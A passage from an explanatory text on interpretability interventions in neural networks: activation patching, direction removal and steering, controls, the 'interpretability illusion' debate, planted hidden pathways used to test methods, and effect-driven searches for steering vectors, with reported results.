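| h₃ | x | 1 | x |

The output always equals x. In a recording, h₁ and h₃ are identical, so a clustering method, a dictionary or a probe would do equally well with either, but only h₃ affects the output. To find this out without reading the weights, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect. Changing h₁ does not change the output, while raising h₃ by 1 raises it by 1.

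### Replacing, removing and adding

One kind of intervention replaces activity from one run with activity from another. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores some of the activity from that run and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activity matters for recalling where a landmark is. The replacement can cover a whole activation vector, a few neurons, or only the part along one direction v of length 1:

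h′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v) v

where h_A is the stored vector and h_B the one being changed.

Another kind removes a direction by projection:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

Removing v leaves no activity along it, so behaviour that depends on v should suffer. But a comment on Mack and Turner's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) points out that removal can also introduce new activity. Suppose the activity is (10, 0) and the second neuron is never active. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives (5, 5), which makes the second neuron strongly active.

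Researchers can also add a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. AxBench tested this form of steering. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet mainly to check that latents had the expected effects, rather than to find the best way of steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effect of adding a direction varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours.

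A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. If two neurons hold the same positive value and the network uses the larger of the two, setting either one to zero changes nothing, even though the network uses that value. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain such backups, which become active only when another component stops working.

### Swapping and zeroing chunks

Wu and colleagues intervened on small recurrent networks and LLaMA-3. In one experiment, a small network was given E and then A, so it predicted B. When they replaced its hidden state with the state for A and gave it B, its prediction shifted to C. Using the state for B and the input C shifted the prediction to D, and using the state for C and the input D shifted it to E.

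This evidence is weaker than it seems because the pairings are the ones that occur in ABCD anyway. If ABCD is the only word in the sequence, each of these letters always has the same successor. The current letter feeds directly into the output, so the network might predict C from the letter B alone. Testing a mismatched pair, such as the state for C with the letter B, would show whether the prediction follows the state or the letter.

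A second experiment separates the two better. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN among Es, then trained both further on a new word, ABCDLMN. The difficult step comes after D, where the networks had learned to predict E but now had to predict L. In one network, whenever D arrived, the researchers replaced the stored state with the one for J and changed the input to K, which makes the network predict L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately during training than the other. Changing only the input did not help, even though L always follows K in the original words, so the stored state must contribute something beyond the letter.

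The substitution supplies the right prediction at the one step that is hard for the network to predict. The result shows that a stored state can be useful in a new word, but it is less clear that the network learned to reuse the state by itself. Testing the network with the substitution switched off would help settle this.

Wu and colleagues changed the activity of neurons in LLaMA-3's "cheese" chunk. When they set these neurons to their average values at a single token of a prompt, the model tended to continue with text about cheese. When they set them to zero, the model sometimes avoided the word "cheese", even with prompts designed to elicit it. Changing the chunks for "cake" and "cheesecake" had similar effects.

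These chunks came from population averaging, which uses labels. Wu and colleagues report only correlations with parts of speech for the chunks found in LLaMA-3 without labels. They report no interventions on those chunks, so whether LLaMA-3 uses them is untested.

Even for the labelled chunks, the evidence is a set of examples, without success rates or a comparison with random sets of neurons. The comparison is especially important for the zeroing experiment, because a chunk can include neurons that have the same value in all text. Imposing the average on such a neuron hardly changes it, but setting it to zero removes a value that is normally present for every token. The model might therefore avoid "cheese" because zeroing causes general damage.

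A researcher could run similar tests on the label-free atoms. An atom's length is arbitrary, so the average activation vector of its group would be a more natural replacement than the atom itself.

### Controls for an intervention

The basic control for the "cheese" chunk is to choose the same number of neurons at random and move them by the same total distance. If the model avoids cheese just as often, the effect isn't specific to the chunk. This control may be too weak, because Mack and Turner found that when random vectors had any effect, they usually led a model to rephrase its normal answer. A stricter control is a real chunk for another concept. Imposing "violin" should produce text about violins without making the model avoid cheese.

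The researcher should also measure behaviour that the unit isn't supposed to affect, such as the model's loss on ordinary text, because strong interventions often damage the model's behaviour in general. Mallavarapu and Gu used a strength of 0.6 when they pushed activity along their axes of style. They found that the text stayed coherent up to about 0.75 on their scale and could become repetitive or ungrammatical beyond that.

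An intervention should keep activity within its normal range, which can be difficult. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof. Suppose all natural activity lies inside a circle of radius 1, and two inputs give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each number does on its own. They also found that several common interventions move language models' activity outside its natural distribution, including replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

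An activation outside its normal range isn't always a problem. In the three-neuron network, an extreme value of h₁ is harmless because h₁ doesn't reach the output, but an unusual value of h₂ is more serious because it changes the output through a connection that is never active on ordinary inputs.

An effect is also much more convincing if it was predicted before the test. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that both respond to "green" and look alike by the usual descriptions. Both are active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

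To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which later latents each one influences, weighting the connections by how often the latents are active together. This combines the two kinds of information in the table above. The ineffective latent connected mainly to latents for hex codes, the strings that specify colours in computer code. They therefore predicted that it would matter for a question about the hex value of green. Suppressing it there changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

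They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one effective latent in each. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the effective latent's average rank was 0.457 when Opus saw only the text that activates each latent, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it saw the output tokens that each latent promotes as well. The connections help, but the predictions are still often wrong, and ten groups is a small test. Researchers normally name a latent using the text that activates it, but with that text alone Opus did barely better than guessing, so such names may be a poor guide to which latent affects the answer.

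### The right answer by the wrong route

An intervention can have the predicted effect and still be misleading. Makelov and colleagues show this by patching their three-neuron network along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction with no h₃ component. Suppose the current input is 1, so the hidden activity is (1, 0, 1), and the replacement comes from a run with input 5. Replacing the activity along v gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network's stored input had changed from 1 to 5, although h₃ is still 1.

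Patching along this direction changes the output, although patching either of its two neurons alone would not. h₁ differs between the runs but can't affect the output, and h₂ can affect the output but is always zero. Patching along their sum uses the difference in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can supply "Mary". To find where the model stores the order of the names, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing the activity along it changes the answer as intended. They then split the direction found in one MLP layer into a part that can affect the layer's output and a part that can't, and patched along the first part alone.

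| Activity replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the vector between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that can affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, as expected from the illusion. The direction between layers keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

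Zhengxuan Wu, who led AxBench, and colleagues including Geiger reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers is a failed search. The percentage fall can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name falls by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could fit that pair without revealing anything general.

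Makelov and colleagues had defended the percentage measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. The top row of the table supports Makelov and colleagues more directly. Replacing the whole layer also replaces the learned direction, yet it barely shifts the answer the intended way, so the rest of the layer normally cancels whatever the learned direction does by itself.

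The reply also applies the test to h₃ in the three-neuron network, a direction that both sides accept as genuine. It calculates that patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output, keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the right answer. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of only 0.45. With the correct length, the patch has its full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't separate the two in this network. It can do more in GPT-2, where each MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

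The deeper disagreement is about what counts as storing information. If we describe the three-neuron network along the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), their contributions to the output are x, −x and x. In this description the misleading direction does carry the input, and another direction cancels its contribution. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues regard such arrangements as facts about the network that a good method should discover. Makelov and colleagues doubt that they are real stores of information because, by their argument, one should exist in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model. Either way, if the rest of the network normally cancels a unit's effect, patching that unit alone doesn't show what the network ordinarily does with it.

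Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't change the models' answers. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to tell which successful interventions depended on them.

Checking whether the altered activity looked normal did not help much in identifying misleading successes. On a task about "he" and "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activity than those that worked properly. Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to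 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

Optimised searches were especially prone to the problem. On the same task, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the easily detected kind. This shows that such a search will use a hidden pathway if there is one, but not how common hidden pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary interventions may therefore be fairly safe, although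 this check would miss pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

### Searching by effect

All of these tests start with a unit and look for its effect. Mack and Turner reversed the order. Their method searches for a vector that changes the model's later activity as much as possible, and a person then reads the resulting text to work out what the vector does. For a single prompt, it adds a vector θ at an early layer and maximises

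Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where Zₜ(θ) is the activation vector at a later layer for token t. The limit R matters, because a small vector has little effect and a large one produces gibberish. Different random starts can lead to different vectors, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat, most only made the model rephrase its usual answer. One made it answer every question as if it were about the video game Minecraft, even when the question was unrelated to the original prompt. Asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish, which players use in the game. It also recommended fish for wolves, which is wrong in the game, although the model answered correctly without the vector when asked about Minecraft directly. The vector produced a coherent mode of behaviour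 but disrupted some of the model's knowledge.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) uses a version that takes less compute. For a small push v at the early layer, the change at the later layer is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers. The method finds the directions with the largest response by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it. If the response is three times as large along one direction as along another, each round multiplies the trial vector's component along the first direction by nine times as much, so that component soon dominates. The search takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which makes it practical to cover a whole model.

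The forum post *Power Steering* tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The model usually copied the pattern of earlier examples and got about 6% right. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers made the model work step by step and raised its accuracy to 90%. The post then tested this vector on other problems.

| Problems | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
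| Similar to the original | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The model could already multiply numbers directly with 97.5% accuracy, so the vector probably helps it handle this format rather than adding a new ability. The drop on hard word problems may be partly because the vector's strength was chosen for the easier format.

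To check whether the direction occurs naturally, the researchers measured how much of the model's unsteered activity lay along it. The amount was 3.68 times that for random directions on arithmetic prompts, but only 0.60 times on word problems without mathematics. This is evidence that the direction is related to arithmetic. However, they measured only the size of the activity, not its sign, and the unsteered model got most of the arithmetic problems wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to reason.

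The three-neuron network shows how searching by effect can go wrong. Its output is most sensitive to the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, but 80% of that vector's squared length lies along h₂, which is never active on ordinary inputs. Unlike clustering and dictionaries, which find what recurs, the search finds what could change the output. Of the three neurons, only h₃ both recurs and can change the output.

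A strong effect doesn't identify a unique unit either. A 2024 forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, describes more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code. They can't all lie close to one "code" direction, because 800 such vectors have a typical cosine similarity of at most about 0.035 with any single direction. Either a very small component of that direction is enough, or the model can produce the same behaviour in many ways.

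Searching by effect can also miss units that matter, because it favours units with dramatic effects over those that make small but constant contributions. The results also depend on the prompts. Ayyub and Strand found mostly superficial changes in code and stories, and clearer effects where a model was balanced between two responses. In their map of a model, they tested only one sign of each vector, so they may have missed behaviour that appears when the vector is reversed.

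Some behaviour may not correspond to a single direction. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* reports training 20 small sets of extra weights to change a model's answers, then trying to reproduce each change by adding a vector instead. This worked well for five of the sets, including one that made the model ask more follow-up questions. Another set made the model rude almost everywhere, but the vector could not reproduce the rudeness.
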